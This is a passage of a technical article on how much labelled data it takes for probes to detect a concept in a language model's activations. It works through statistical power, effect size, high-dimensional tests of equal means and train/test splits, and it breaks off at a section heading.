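# Statistical power of probes: how much data it takes to detect a concept in a model's activations

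## What it means to test whether activations encode a concept

A language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers, transforms them in a series of steps called layers, and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The vector of numbers computed at one layer for one token is an *activation*, and it has d coordinates. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and d = 4,096. Researchers who study these networks often want to know whether activations carry information about a *concept*, meaning any property of the text or of the model's state that someone can label as present or absent, such as whether a passage expresses ambition, a statement is false, or the user is angry. To find out, they usually train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activation.

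Neuroscientists trained classifiers of this kind on brain recordings before machine-learning researchers took up the idea (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021, *Probing artificial neural networks*). If the classifier succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the activations carry some information about the label. Some researchers have also taken low accuracy to mean that the property was absent from the activations, or at least not usable. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2022) critical review of the method, quotes several of them. That inference is sound only if the probe would probably have succeeded if the concept had been present. The probability that it would have succeeded is the *statistical power* of the test.

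### From text to a held-out score

Testing whether activations encode a concept first requires labelled passages, and producing them takes most of the work. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took templates of one to three sentences from Project Gutenberg books and had GPT-4o write two new passages on the pattern of each template, one with the concept and one without. In one ambition pair, a character aims to reach a million followers within the year, and in the other passage a character needs the followers to see a post. The shared pattern is meant to keep sentence structure from giving away the label. They then relabelled every passage with a second prompt, which they had refined to more than 90% accuracy on at least 360 hand-labelled examples, and kept only the pairs whose passages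 received opposite labels. This left 11,854 passages for ambition, though the method surely leaves some wrong labels in the datasets.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compares ways to summarise a passage as a single vector, using real text and 17 concepts. Each concept had 700 positive and 700 negative passages for training and 300 of each for testing.

The researcher runs every passage through the model and records one vector per layer, usually the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. A linear probe computes a score w·x + b from the activation x, where w is a vector of d weights and b is an offset. Logistic regression, the most common version, converts the score into a probability and chooses w and b so that the probabilities fit the training labels as well as possible.

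A good fit to the training labels doesn't by itself show that activations encode a concept. With d + 1 or fewer training examples, barring accidental alignments among them, some choice of w and b reproduces any labelling, even one made by coin flips. Agarwal's 1,400 training passages are well below that limit for Llama-3-8B. Probes are therefore tested on held-out data. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained on 70% of their passages, kept 10% for validation and computed accuracy on the remaining 20%. Their ambition probe for Llama-3-8B scored 81% at layer 1, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32.

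Unlike accuracy, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the cut-off between "present" and "absent" lies. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting one half. Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Seven of the nine positive–negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.78, while a cut-off at 0.5 classifies four of the six examples correctly. A score unrelated to the label has an expected AUC of 0.5 whatever the share of positives, but the accuracy of an uninformative probe can depend on that share. If 90% of examples are negative, a probe that always outputs "absent" is 90% accurate.

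### Level, power and effect size

Suppose we test a trained probe on 100 fresh examples, 50 with the concept and 50 without. The *null hypothesis* is that activations carry no signal about the label. If it is true, a probe that gives both answers equally often has a one-half chance of getting each example right. The *level* of the test is the false positive rate the researcher will accept, often 5%. Random guessing gets at least 58 of 100 right 6.7% of the time and at least 59 right 4.4% of the time, so a one-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 59 correct answers.

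Now suppose that the null hypothesis is false and the probe's true accuracy, the figure it would reach on an endless supply of test examples, is 60%. It will not reliably get 59 out of 100. The binomial distribution gives the chances:

| True accuracy of the probe | Chance of at least 59 correct out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% (null hypothesis) | 4.4% |
| 55% | 24% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 65% | 91% |
| 70% | 99% |

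The figures below the first row are the power of the test against each alternative. A probe with a true accuracy of 60% fails this test 38% of the time by chance. If "no signal" and "60% accuracy" were equally likely beforehand, a failure raises the probability of "no signal" to only about 72%. With 200 test examples, the accuracy needed to pass falls to 56.5% (113 correct), and the power against 60% rises to about 86%.

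Critics of probing have mostly worried about false positives. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) distinguishes control tasks, which check how well a probe does on meaningless labels and help show whether to trust a positive finding, from power analysis, which determines when a null finding is informative.

The *effect size* is the distance between the truth and the null hypothesis, which is ten percentage points of accuracy in the example. Researchers can also choose the power first and solve for the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest signal that a design would find with that power. For 100 test examples and 80% power, this corresponds to a true accuracy of about 63%. Agarwal set a minimum detectable effect of 0.05 AUC before running the main comparison, which is still unusual in this literature.

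Accuracy describes one trained probe, but an effect size that describes the activations is more convenient for theory. The usual choice is the *separation* s, also called the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance between the two class means in units of within-class spread. It is given by s² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes and Σ is the covariance matrix that both classes share. If the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the best possible classifier is linear. Its accuracy on balanced classes is Φ(s/2) and its AUC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A separation of about 0.51 gives an accuracy of 60% and an AUC of 0.64, a separation of 1 gives 69% and 0.76, and a separation of 2 gives 84% and 0.92.

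These are upper limits, and a probe trained on limited data falls short of them. The 60% in the example could therefore mean that the signal is weak, or that it is strong but the probe was badly trained. More training examples might show which is true, but more test examples would not.

### Detecting, classifying and locating

"Does layer 15 encode ambition?" can mean at least three things, which need very different amounts of data. *Detection* is deciding whether labels and activations are related at all. *Classification* is labelling single new passages well. *Localisation* is finding which of the 4,096 coordinates carry the signal.

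Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, compared detection with classification for two Gaussian classes whose shared covariance is known. At a fixed separation, the number of examples needed for detection grows only a little faster than √d, where d is the number of activation dimensions. The number needed for prediction typically grows in proportion to d. When d is 4,096, √d is 64, though these figures describe rates of growth, not sample sizes. A classifier needs a direction in activation space, which requires estimating d weights, each with its own error. Detection only requires deciding whether the classes differ, and the overall distance between their averages can be enough to show that even when the estimated direction is poor.

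People who train a probe and compare its accuracy with chance are using classification to detect a concept. Ramdas and colleagues found that this loses little statistical power, contrary to their expectations. The accuracy test matches the best possible rate but is worse by a constant factor. They still warn against it when data are scarce, as they are for most people with a few hundred hand-labelled examples.

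A detected signal may be too weak to be useful for classification. If s is 0.5, no amount of data will lift a linear probe above about 60% accuracy in the Gaussian case, though enough data will show that the signal exists. With 10,000 balanced test examples, an accuracy of about 50.8% is significantly above chance in a one-sided test at the 5% level, but a monitor that flags individual conversations needs much higher accuracy.

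Identifying which neurons carry a concept is harder still. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (2014) studies the case where only a few coordinates out of very many carry a signal, and the signal is weak. If the signals are too rare and too weak, no test can do better than guessing: its false-positive and false-negative rates add up to 1 in the limit. If they are strong enough, some method can recover exactly the right coordinates. Between these two cases, a test can detect that signals are present, but no method can reliably list the coordinates that carry them. A researcher who detects a concept and then reads the probe's largest weights as "the ambition neurons" may be working in this middle region.

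### Present, or within reach of a linear probe

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to a family of predictors. The information an activation carries about a concept is how much the activation lowers the best average log loss the family can achieve. If the family contains every function, this equals Shannon's mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors, it is roughly what a linear probe measures. In this framework, unlike Shannon's, computation can create usable information. The paper's opening example is an intercepted message in cipher, which holds the same Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For a reader with an ordinary computer, it holds practically no usable information until it is decrypted.

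The distinction matters because the unrestricted version of the question has a known answer. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) assumes that different sentences never produce identical activations, which is nearly always safe for vectors of real numbers. Some function then maps the activations back to the sentence, so they contain at least as much Shannon information about any property of the sentence as the sentence itself does. They can't contain more, because processing never adds information. With a flexible enough probe and enough data, anyone could recover from the activations anything computable from the text.

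Neuroscientists call this trap "decoding from the retina". A good enough decoder could identify objects from retinal signals, but that wouldn't mean the retina recognises objects. Abdelwahab and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem. They averaged the word vectors that Llama-3-8B looks up before its first layer, which carry no information about context, and trained a linear probe on that average. The probe reached 87% for ambition, so on short passages the choice of words was nearly enough to detect the concept.

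The claim that activations encode a concept is incomplete unless it specifies the family of probes. Ivanova and colleagues argue that when the question is how a network structures its information, the probe's functional form is itself the hypothesis.

Researchers have long disagreed about which family of probes to use. Defenders of linear probes argue that a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of coordinates, so if it works, the network has already put the information into a simple form. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network used as a probe, can combine several features into one that the model itself never computes. Pimentel and colleagues reply that a better probe always gives a tighter lower bound on the mutual information, so researchers should use the best probe they can train. They are right about the bound, but their own theorem implies that the mutual information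 is not a finding about the network. They end by calling for a proper definition of *ease of extraction*, which is what users of simple probes wanted to measure. People also often defend linear probes as imitations of how the next layer reads the activations, but Ivanova and colleagues point out that most layer-to-layer transformations are non-linear, so a later layer may well use information that a linear probe misses.

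Whether a probe finds a concept can also depend on how the labels are defined. Othello-GPT is a small network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The first study of it used the labels "black", "white" and "empty", and recovered the state of the board with non-linear probes but not with linear ones. Neel Nanda then relabelled the pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes worked.

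Flexible probes also reduce statistical power, as an experiment by Pimentel and colleagues shows. They compared BERT, a language model, with fastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's activations must hold at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText's vectors, because the activations determine the word. The researchers trained 50 deep MLPs for each estimate and kept the best. The estimate for BERT was still lower than the one for fastText in six of eleven languages, though only slightly in Telugu, so the probes missed some of the information in BERT's activations. For Turkish, with 37,769 training tokens, the gap was 0.13 bits.

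Non-linear probes make less difference on newer models. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that they raised accuracy but did not change the ranking of models or the pattern across layers. Agarwal compared linear probes with two-layer MLPs on all 17 concepts. For frustration, film-review sentiment, toxicity and deference, the MLP was ahead by at least 0.03 AUC on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Agarwal had set the minimum detectable effect at 0.05, so the smaller gaps may be noise. For causation, contrast and hedging, both probes stayed near chance and the MLP did worse than the linear probe, which Agarwal attributes to overfitting. Legal formality and negation density appear in both groups, which must be an error. A linear probe seems the sensible default for detecting a concept with a modest dataset, provided that a negative result is treated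 as evidence only against linearly readable information.

### Linear probing as a test of equal means

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction if and only if the mean activation differs between at least two classes. This holds for any loss function that is convex in the probe's score, such as the logistic loss.

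One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within each class is at least as large as the loss at that class's average score. The score is linear, so a class's average score is the score of its mean activation. If the classes have the same mean activation, they also have the same average score, and a constant predictor that always outputs that score does at least as well as the original probe.

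Conversely, if the class means μ₁ and μ₀ differ, logistic regression can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. Let π be the share of positives, and set the weights w to zero and the offset to its best value, so that the model predicts the same probability for every input. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to w is then −π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀). This is nonzero because the means differ, so a small step along μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss. Training that starts from this point moves first along the difference between the class means.

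Belrose and colleagues used the result to delete concepts. They transformed BERT's activations for short biographies so that the means for men and women were equal, and logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The theorem covers only convex losses, so it does not apply to accuracy or AUC, as He and colleagues point out for AUC. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for every calm text, +1 for three quarters of angry texts and −3 for the rest. Both class means are 0, and logistic regression gives the coordinate a weight of zero. Yet the rule "angry if above 0.5" is right for 87.5% of a balanced sample, and the raw coordinate has an AUC of 0.75. A non-linear probe would separate the two classes perfectly.

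There are two null hypotheses: that activations are independent of the label, and that the class means are equal. Independence implies equal means, but equal means do not imply independence, as the angry texts show. Rejecting equal means therefore also rejects independence, while failing to reject equal means does not rule out a non-linear signal. The two hypotheses are equivalent when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, which is why Ramdas and colleagues could treat comparing a linear classifier with chance as a test of whether μ₁ = μ₀.

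The theorem concerns true means, taken over all the text that a dataset represents. A researcher has only sample means, which will differ in practically all 4,096 coordinates even if the labels are coin flips. He and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which an eraser has made the class means equal on the data used to fit it. A fully trained logistic probe then has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on that data by construction, which is no evidence about new data. Whether a linear probe has found a concept therefore depends on whether the gap between the class means is larger than sampling noise would produce, and each additional coordinate adds noise.

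## How signal strength and dimension set the sample size

High dimension increases the required sample size when a researcher has to find a direction in the same limited data used to test it. If the researcher already has a direction, such as a probe trained on another dataset or a direction from published work, each example's 4,096 coordinates reduce to one score. The required sample size then depends only on how far apart the two classes' scores are.

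### A probe with a fixed direction

Suppose the activations in both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, and their means differ by δ. The scores w·x are then Gaussian too, with means that lie w·δ apart and a variance of wᵀΣw in each class. Draw one positive and one negative example at random and subtract the negative's score from the positive's. The difference has mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀΣw, because the variances of independent quantities add. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

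AUC(w) = Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw))

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio w·δ/√(wᵀΣw) is largest when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. Its maximum is the separation s, so the best possible AUC is Φ(s/√2). Any other direction has a smaller ratio, which is the probe's *effective separation*. Substituting it for s in the same formula gives the probe's AUC.

A held-out sample only yields an estimate of this AUC, which is the share of positive–negative pairs in the right order. Statisticians know the count of such pairs as the Mann–Whitney statistic. If the scores have nothing to do with the labels, every way of assigning the labels to the ranked scores is equally likely. The variance under the null hypothesis therefore doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* uses the exact result for n₊ positives and n₋ negatives without ties:

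σ₀² = (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12n₊n₋)

With n examples split equally between the classes, the variance of the estimated AUC under the null hypothesis, σ₀², is about 1/(3n). A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the estimated AUC exceeds 0.5 by more than 1.645σ₀. For the estimate to exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true AUC must be another 0.84σ₀ higher, or about 2.49σ₀ above 0.5. Solving for n gives n ≈ 2.06/(AUC − 0.5)². The table also gives the number of examples needed to test the same probe's accuracy, from the same kind of calculation.

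| True AUC | Effective separation | Accuracy of the same probe | Held-out examples, AUC test | Held-out examples, accuracy test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 53.5% | 825 | 1,230 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 57.1% | 206 | 306 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 64.5% | 52 | 74 |

Halving the distance from chance quadruples the required sample size. For weak signals, the AUC test needs about 26/s² examples and the accuracy test about 39/s², or 1.5 times as many. The accuracy test needs more because accuracy depends only on which side of the cut-off each score falls, not how far from it. The AUC uses the full ranking of the scores, and a t-test on the scores, the best choice for Gaussian data, would need only about 5% fewer examples.

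These counts are approximate because the calculation uses the spread under the null hypothesis even when there is a signal. At an AUC of 0.70 the real spread is a little smaller, so 52 examples give a power of about 82%. The formula also assumes that one fixed probe scores one held-out sample. Pooling scores across cross-validation folds inflates the variance.

### When one class is rare

Many concepts that matter for monitoring are rare, and negatives are usually cheap to collect. The variance formula shows how far extra negatives can help. It can be rewritten as

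σ₀² = 1/(12n₊) + (n₊ + 1)/(12n₊n₋)

Only the second term shrinks as negatives are added, so the variance can't fall below 1/(12n₊). With 20 positives and 20 negatives, the smallest AUC that the test detects with 80% power is about 0.73. With 200 negatives, it falls to 0.67, and no number of negatives would bring it below 0.66.

Compared with a balanced sample, unlimited negatives can at most halve the number of positives a study needs. Detecting an AUC of 0.55 takes about 412 positives in a balanced sample and about 206 with unlimited negatives. If the total number of examples is fixed, however, a balanced sample gives the most power. Detecting the same AUC takes about 2,290 examples when 10% are positive, compared with 825 when half are. So when labelling is the bottleneck and researchers can choose which passages to label, it is worth putting considerable effort into finding more positives.

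### Learning the direction

Now suppose the researcher must estimate the direction from n training examples, half of them positive. For simplicity, assume Σ is known and rescale the activations so that the noise has variance 1 in every direction. The natural estimate of δ is the difference between the two sample means. The error in each coordinate has variance 4/n, so the full error vector has a squared length of about 4d/n, compared with s² for the true difference.

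A probe that uses the estimated difference as its weights has an effective separation of roughly

s² / √(s² + 4d/n)

Ramdas and colleagues give an equivalent formula for the error of Fisher's linear discriminant. The formula becomes exact as n and d grow in proportion. The probe is nearly as good as the best possible probe when n is far above 4d/s², but most of its weight vector is noise when n is far below that. The next table uses d = 4,096.

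| Training examples | AUC if s = 1 | Held-out examples needed if s = 1 | AUC if s = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.53 | 2,150 | 0.62 |
| 1,400 | 0.58 | 333 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 73 | 0.88 |
| Unlimited | 0.76 | 30 | 0.92 |

With the right direction, 30 held-out examples would be enough to detect a concept with s = 1. If the researcher had to learn the direction from 200 training examples, they would need over 2,000 held-out ones to see that the probe does better than chance. Someone who trained on 200 passages, tested on 100 and got an AUC of 0.52 would have learned almost nothing about the model.

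The table gives orders of magnitude and isn't a forecast for Llama-3-8B. It assumes that the covariance is known, which is optimistic, and that nothing is known in advance about where the signal lies, which may be too pessimistic. If the signal lies in a few coordinates, or in the directions in which activations vary most, a suitable method can find it with less data.

### Training scores and the naive estimate of separation

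The same noise makes any score computed on the training data misleading. A linear probe has d + 1 free parameters, so it can fit any labels on up to d + 1 examples by solving the equation w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for each one. Classification is easier than solving these equations because each output only has to fall on the correct side of the cut-off. Even when the labels are coin flips, a probe is more likely than not to separate the classes perfectly until n reaches 2(d + 1), which is 8,194 examples for Llama-3-8B.

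A *permutation test* compares the real score with the scores obtained after shuffling the labels and repeating the analysis. It cannot detect a signal from training accuracy in high dimension, because training accuracy is 100% for the real labels and for every shuffle. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues point out in the 2016 preprint of *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* that, for any fixed effect size, the power of such a test tends to zero as the dimension grows.

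Estimates of s go wrong in a similar way. The obvious method puts the sample means and an estimated covariance into s² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, but the squared difference between sample means includes the noise term 4d/n, which is always positive. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* tested this method on synthetic data with d = 768, n = 300 and a true separation of zero, and got an estimate of 3.24. The noise term alone would give √(4 × 768/300) = 3.2, so it accounts for practically all of the error. A true separation of 3.24 would mean an AUC of 0.99.

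The paper's remedy is *cross-fitting*. It splits the sample into halves A and B, estimates the mean difference in each, and computes δ̂ₐᵀΣ̂ₐ⁻¹δ̂ᵦ. Here Σ̂ₐ is the covariance estimated from half A, pulled towards a simpler form so that it has an inverse. The result is averaged over four random splits. Because the errors in the two halves are independent, their product averages to zero. On the same data, the cross-fitted estimate was 0.50.

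The cross-fitted estimate is much closer to zero, but still not zero. An estimate of s² fluctuates around its true value, and taking the square root makes small fluctuations larger (0.25 becomes 0.5). With 300 examples in 768 dimensions, a cross-fitted s of 0.5 is therefore no evidence of a signal. The difference between naive and cross-fitted estimates matters most in pilot studies, where a researcher who plugs a naive s of 3 into the sample-size formulas will conclude that a handful of examples is enough.

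### Testing the means without inverting the covariance

If the aim is only detection, there is no need to train a probe. By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, a linear probe can beat a constant prediction only if the class means differ, and statisticians have tested for equal means since long before anyone probed a language model. The classical method is Hotelling's T² test of 1931, which extends the t-test to vectors. Up to a scaling factor, its statistic is

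T² = (μ̂₁ − μ̂₀)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (μ̂₁ − μ̂₀)

where μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ are the sample means and Σ̂ is the covariance estimated from the spread within both classes.

The covariance estimate Σ̂ has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, or about 8.4 million when d = 4,096. Its rank is at most n − 2 with n examples, so if d is larger than n − 2, the estimated variance is zero in some directions, Σ̂ has no inverse and Hotelling's T² doesn't exist. Even when Σ̂ has an inverse, the estimates can be poor. If the noise has a true variance of 1 in every direction and d is half of n, the estimated variances along the principal directions of Σ̂ range from about 0.09 to 2.9 for large samples. Inverting them gives some directions over 30 times as much weight as others because of sampling error alone.

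Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) report that the test is as good as any test can be when d/n, the ratio of dimension to sample size, tends to zero. If d/n settles at a fixed value below 1, the test loses power even as n grows, and when that value is near 1, its power is little higher than its false positive rate.

In 1996, Bai and Saranadasa proposed a simple alternative that leaves out Σ̂⁻¹. Their statistic is essentially the squared distance between the sample means, ‖μ̂₁ − μ̂₀‖², compared with what noise alone would produce. This only requires estimates of overall variance, which are easy to get even when d is much larger than n. Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, remove the noise term differently. The squared distance can be expanded into products between pairs of examples, including each example's product with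 itself, and these self-products inflate it. Chen and Qin drop them and average the remaining products, so the expected value of their statistic is exactly the squared distance between the true means. Cross-fitting works for the same reason, since it never multiplies an example's error by itself.

An example shows why such a test can succeed where a probe struggles. Let d = 4,096 and n = 900, with equal classes and independent noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. Without any signal, the squared distance between the sample means has an average of 4d/n = 18.2 and a standard deviation of (4/n)√(2d) = 0.40. The noise is large but predictable, because its average grows in proportion to d while its standard deviation grows only with √d. A true separation of 1 raises the average distance to 19.2, an increase of 2.5 standard deviations, which is enough for a power of nearly 80%.

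This is where the √d and d rates mentioned earlier come from. Detection becomes possible once s² exceeds a multiple of √d/n, while estimating the direction well requires a multiple of d/n, because the noise in the estimate has a squared length of 4d/n. Ramdas and colleagues prove that no test can improve on the detection rate in the worst case, and their approximate formula for the best achievable power with balanced classes and a weak signal is

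power ≈ Φ(−1.645 + ns²/(4√(2d)))

For 80% power, this gives n ≈ 14√d/s². When d = 4,096, that is about 3,600 examples for s = 0.5, 900 for s = 1 and 225 for s = 2. The full formula, which accounts for the extra variance from the signal, raises these figures by about 5%.

In the same example, the direction estimated from all 900 passages would have a cosine of only 0.23 with the true direction, where 1 means they match and 0 means they are perpendicular. Used as a probe, it would be about 54.5% accurate, compared with 69% for the best probe. Raising the cosine to 0.9 would take about 70,000 examples. A study can thus establish that a concept is present at a layer and still have a direction that is nearly useless for monitoring or steering.

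All this assumes that the noise is equal in every direction. Otherwise, the power of Bai and Saranadasa's test depends on n‖δ‖²/√(tr(Σ²)), where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions and equals d when all variances are 1. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 4,095 have 1, √(tr(Σ²)) rises from 64 to about 10,000, and the squared mean difference must be 156 times as large to give the same power at the same n. Srivastava and Du's 2008 version avoids this by dividing each coordinate by its own variance, though it doesn't correct for correlations between coordinates. Standardising activations before probing has the same effect.

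These tests add up evidence from all coordinates, so they suit *dense* signals, which shift many coordinates a little. Other tests do better when only a few coordinates shift.

### What it costs to test through accuracy

Most people will keep training probes because a probe also gives them a direction. How much power do they lose by using the probe's held-out accuracy as the test?

Ramdas and colleagues found that, for Gaussian classes with a weak signal and with d and n growing in proportion, the accuracy test needs at least √π ≈ 1.77 times as many examples as the corresponding test of means. For s = 1 and d = 4,096, this raises the requirement from 900 examples to about 1,600, half for training and half for testing. The factor is the same whether the covariance is known, replaced by the identity matrix, or reduced to its diagonal, as long as the probe and the test of means treat it the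 same way. In simulations with d = 200 and 200 examples per class, the measured power of the accuracy tests closely matched the formulas.

Part of the loss comes from splitting the data, and the rest from reducing each score to right or wrong. Computing the AUC on the held-out half recovers some of the second part. By the formulas above, this lowers the factor from 1.77 to √(2π/3), or about 1.45.

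In their 2016 preprint, Rosenblatt and colleagues gave a larger factor of 2π, about 6.3, which they deduced from the first draft of the paper by Ramdas and colleagues. The published analysis supersedes that figure.

Tests can lose power in small samples even when asymptotic theory does not predict it. *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2021) compares direct tests with accuracy tests based on linear discriminants and support vector machines, using 40 simulated examples in 23 dimensions. The simulated signal was an equal shift in every coordinate, and all thresholds were set by permutation. The direct tests had more power, most visibly at an intermediate signal of s ≈ 1.1. The pattern also held with 400 examples in 230 dimensions and, less clearly, with heavy-tailed noise.

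The preprint also compares a direct test with an accuracy test on brain scans. About 200 people each listened to 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds, and the researchers tested every small region of 27 voxels for a difference between the two. The direct test found 1,232 regions and the accuracy test found 441, with 399 found by both. Nobody knows which regions truly respond to voices, so the extra discoveries can't be checked one by one. But both analyses used the same permutations and the same control of false discoveries, so a difference in power is the most likely explanation.

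Rosenblatt and colleagues consider four causes:

- Accuracy moves in steps. With 20 test examples, chance alone produces 14 or more correct answers 5.8% of the time, so a 5% test has to demand 15, and its real false positive rate is 2.1%. The unused part of the allowance costs power.
- Their simulations mostly used shifts in the mean, for which the direct tests were designed.
- Examples that are held out for testing can't help to estimate the direction.
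- The amount of regularisation that suits prediction may not suit detection.

The steps don't seem to be the main cause. In the preprint, a randomised rule that used the full 5% improved the accuracy tests only slightly. Averaging accuracy over many resampled test sets, which makes the steps finer, helped more but did not eliminate the gap.

Direct tests also have weaknesses. When the simulated signal lay along a low-variance direction, regularised tests of either kind could miss it, and unregularised ones did best. According to Ramdas and colleagues, heavier tails also shrink the advantage of direct tests, lowering the factor of 1.77 to about 1.33 for the heaviest-tailed t-distributions their theorem covers. Some earlier studies found accuracy tests more powerful, for instance with decision trees on sparse shifts, or with neural networks on low-dimensional data where the network could learn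 useful features.

Ramdas and colleagues warn against accuracy tests when data are scarce and the researcher can say what kind of difference to expect. They recommend a flexible classifier when data are abundant and the difference is hard to specify. Linear probing usually fits the first case, because the expected difference is a shift in the mean. A direct test of means is easy to add to such a study and may detect a signal that the probe's accuracy is too noisy to reveal.

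### Dividing the sample between training and testing

When the signal is weak, a test for a concept has the most power if half the data is used to train the probe and half to test it. The probe's effective separation grows with the square root of the training set's size, the precision of the test grows with the square root of the test set's size, and power depends on the product of the two. The usual machine-learning practice of putting 70% or 80% of the data into training produces a better probe but leaves too little data for the test. Ramdas and colleagues prove that the equal split is best for balanced classes and a covariance that doesn't have to be estimated, and say it is unknown whether the result extends to estimated covariances.

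With 2,000 examples, s = 1 and d = 4,096, an 80/20 split gives a probe with a true accuracy of 55.9%, and the accuracy test on 400 examples has a power of 77%. An even split lowers the accuracy to 54.8% but raises the power to 92%, because it leaves 1,000 examples for testing. When the signal is strong, the probe needs fewer examples to learn its direction, so the best split leaves even more of the data for testing. In this model, training on more than half of the data never improves a detection study's power.

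Ali and Olivetti note in *Classification-based Tests for Neuroimaging Data Analysis* that tuning a probe's settings leaves fewer examples for training and testing it, since each step needs data that the others haven't used. They simulated datasets of 10 to 100 examples in up to 300 dimensions, with the signal in only some of them. Classifiers with more settings to tune missed more real differences, even when the true boundary between the classes was non-linear and a flexible classifier should have had the advantage.

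Cross-validation eases the conflict between training and testing by using every example for both. It divides the data into k folds and tests on each in turn after training on the others. Ali and Olivetti found that larger values of k reduced missed detections, which they attribute to the larger training sets. False positives also increased, so part of the apparent gain came from a more lenient test.

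### When examples and dimensions are about equally numerous

The formulas so far describe a probe built from the difference in means. Most researchers use logistic regression, which behaves differently when n and d are of similar size. If some direction separates the training examples perfectly, scaling up the weights along that direction always lowers the logistic loss, so no finite weights minimise it. Adding a *ridge* penalty, λ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector, makes the solution finite. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build a probing method around this penalty. They choose λ on validation data separately for each model, layer and concept, and analyse its effect theoretically.

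In one model of probing, the activations are Gaussian with independent coordinates of equal variance, and the probability of a positive label is a logistic function of the activation's score along one true direction. As the number of labeled examples n and the activation dimension d grow in proportion, the learned weights split into a part of length a along the true direction and a part of length b at right angles to it. Both lengths approach fixed values, found by solving three equations that involve only the ratio n/d, the penalty λ and the signal strength. Held-out accuracy then depends on the signal strength and on a/b, since the part at right angles adds only noise.

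Under this model, accuracy depends on n and d only through their ratio, so activations with twice as many dimensions need twice as many examples for the same result. The same is true of the simpler formula for the difference in means, where the noise term is 4d/n. Accuracy can also rise and then fall as the penalty λ grows, so the choice of λ matters. The cosine between the learned and the true direction is a/√(a² + b²), and two probes trained on independent samples should have a cosine with each other of about the square of this, a²/(a² + b²). If two such probes have a cosine of 0.25, each probably has a cosine of about 0.5 with the true direction. This is a convenient check because nobody can observe the true direction.

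Gao and colleagues measured agreement between probes trained on overlapping samples of real activations. They trained a probe 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the data, and compared the resulting directions. The median agreement, averaged over layers, was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. Any two of these probes shared about 80% of their examples, and therefore much of their noise, so they agreed more than probes trained on independent samples would, and 0.90 can't be converted into a cosine with the true direction.

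They also tested the theory's predictions about sample size in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. In each, they trained probes on six different fractions of the data and compared held-out accuracy with a prediction derived from the theory. The median rank correlation was 0.86. This is weaker support than it appears, because the figure is for the best penalty on the grid and d was constant within each combination. Any prediction that rises with n would have correlated well with accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that accuracy depends on the ratio n/d rather than on n alone. Showing that would require comparing models of different widths at the same ratio.

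The practical case for tuning the penalty is stronger. Across six models and six datasets, the tuned probe was on average 3.5 percentage points more accurate over all layers than logistic regression with a fixed, weak penalty. For hate speech in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0%. A probe built from the raw difference in means was on average 7.2 points less accurate than the tuned probe. That probe is the classifier counterpart of Bai and Saranadasa's test, since both replace the covariance with the identity matrix. Its lower accuracy suggests that the unequal variances and correlations of real activations matter considerably. A null result from a probe with a default penalty may be due as much to the penalty as to the model.

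## When only a few coordinates carry the concept

If a concept shifts only four of 4,096 coordinates, the other 4,092 add only noise to a direct test of means. A test for a few large shifts can detect the concept with far fewer examples, but it does worse when the concept shifts hundreds of coordinates slightly. Researchers rarely know in advance which case applies, so statisticians have developed tests that do reasonably well in both.

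### The sparse-means problem

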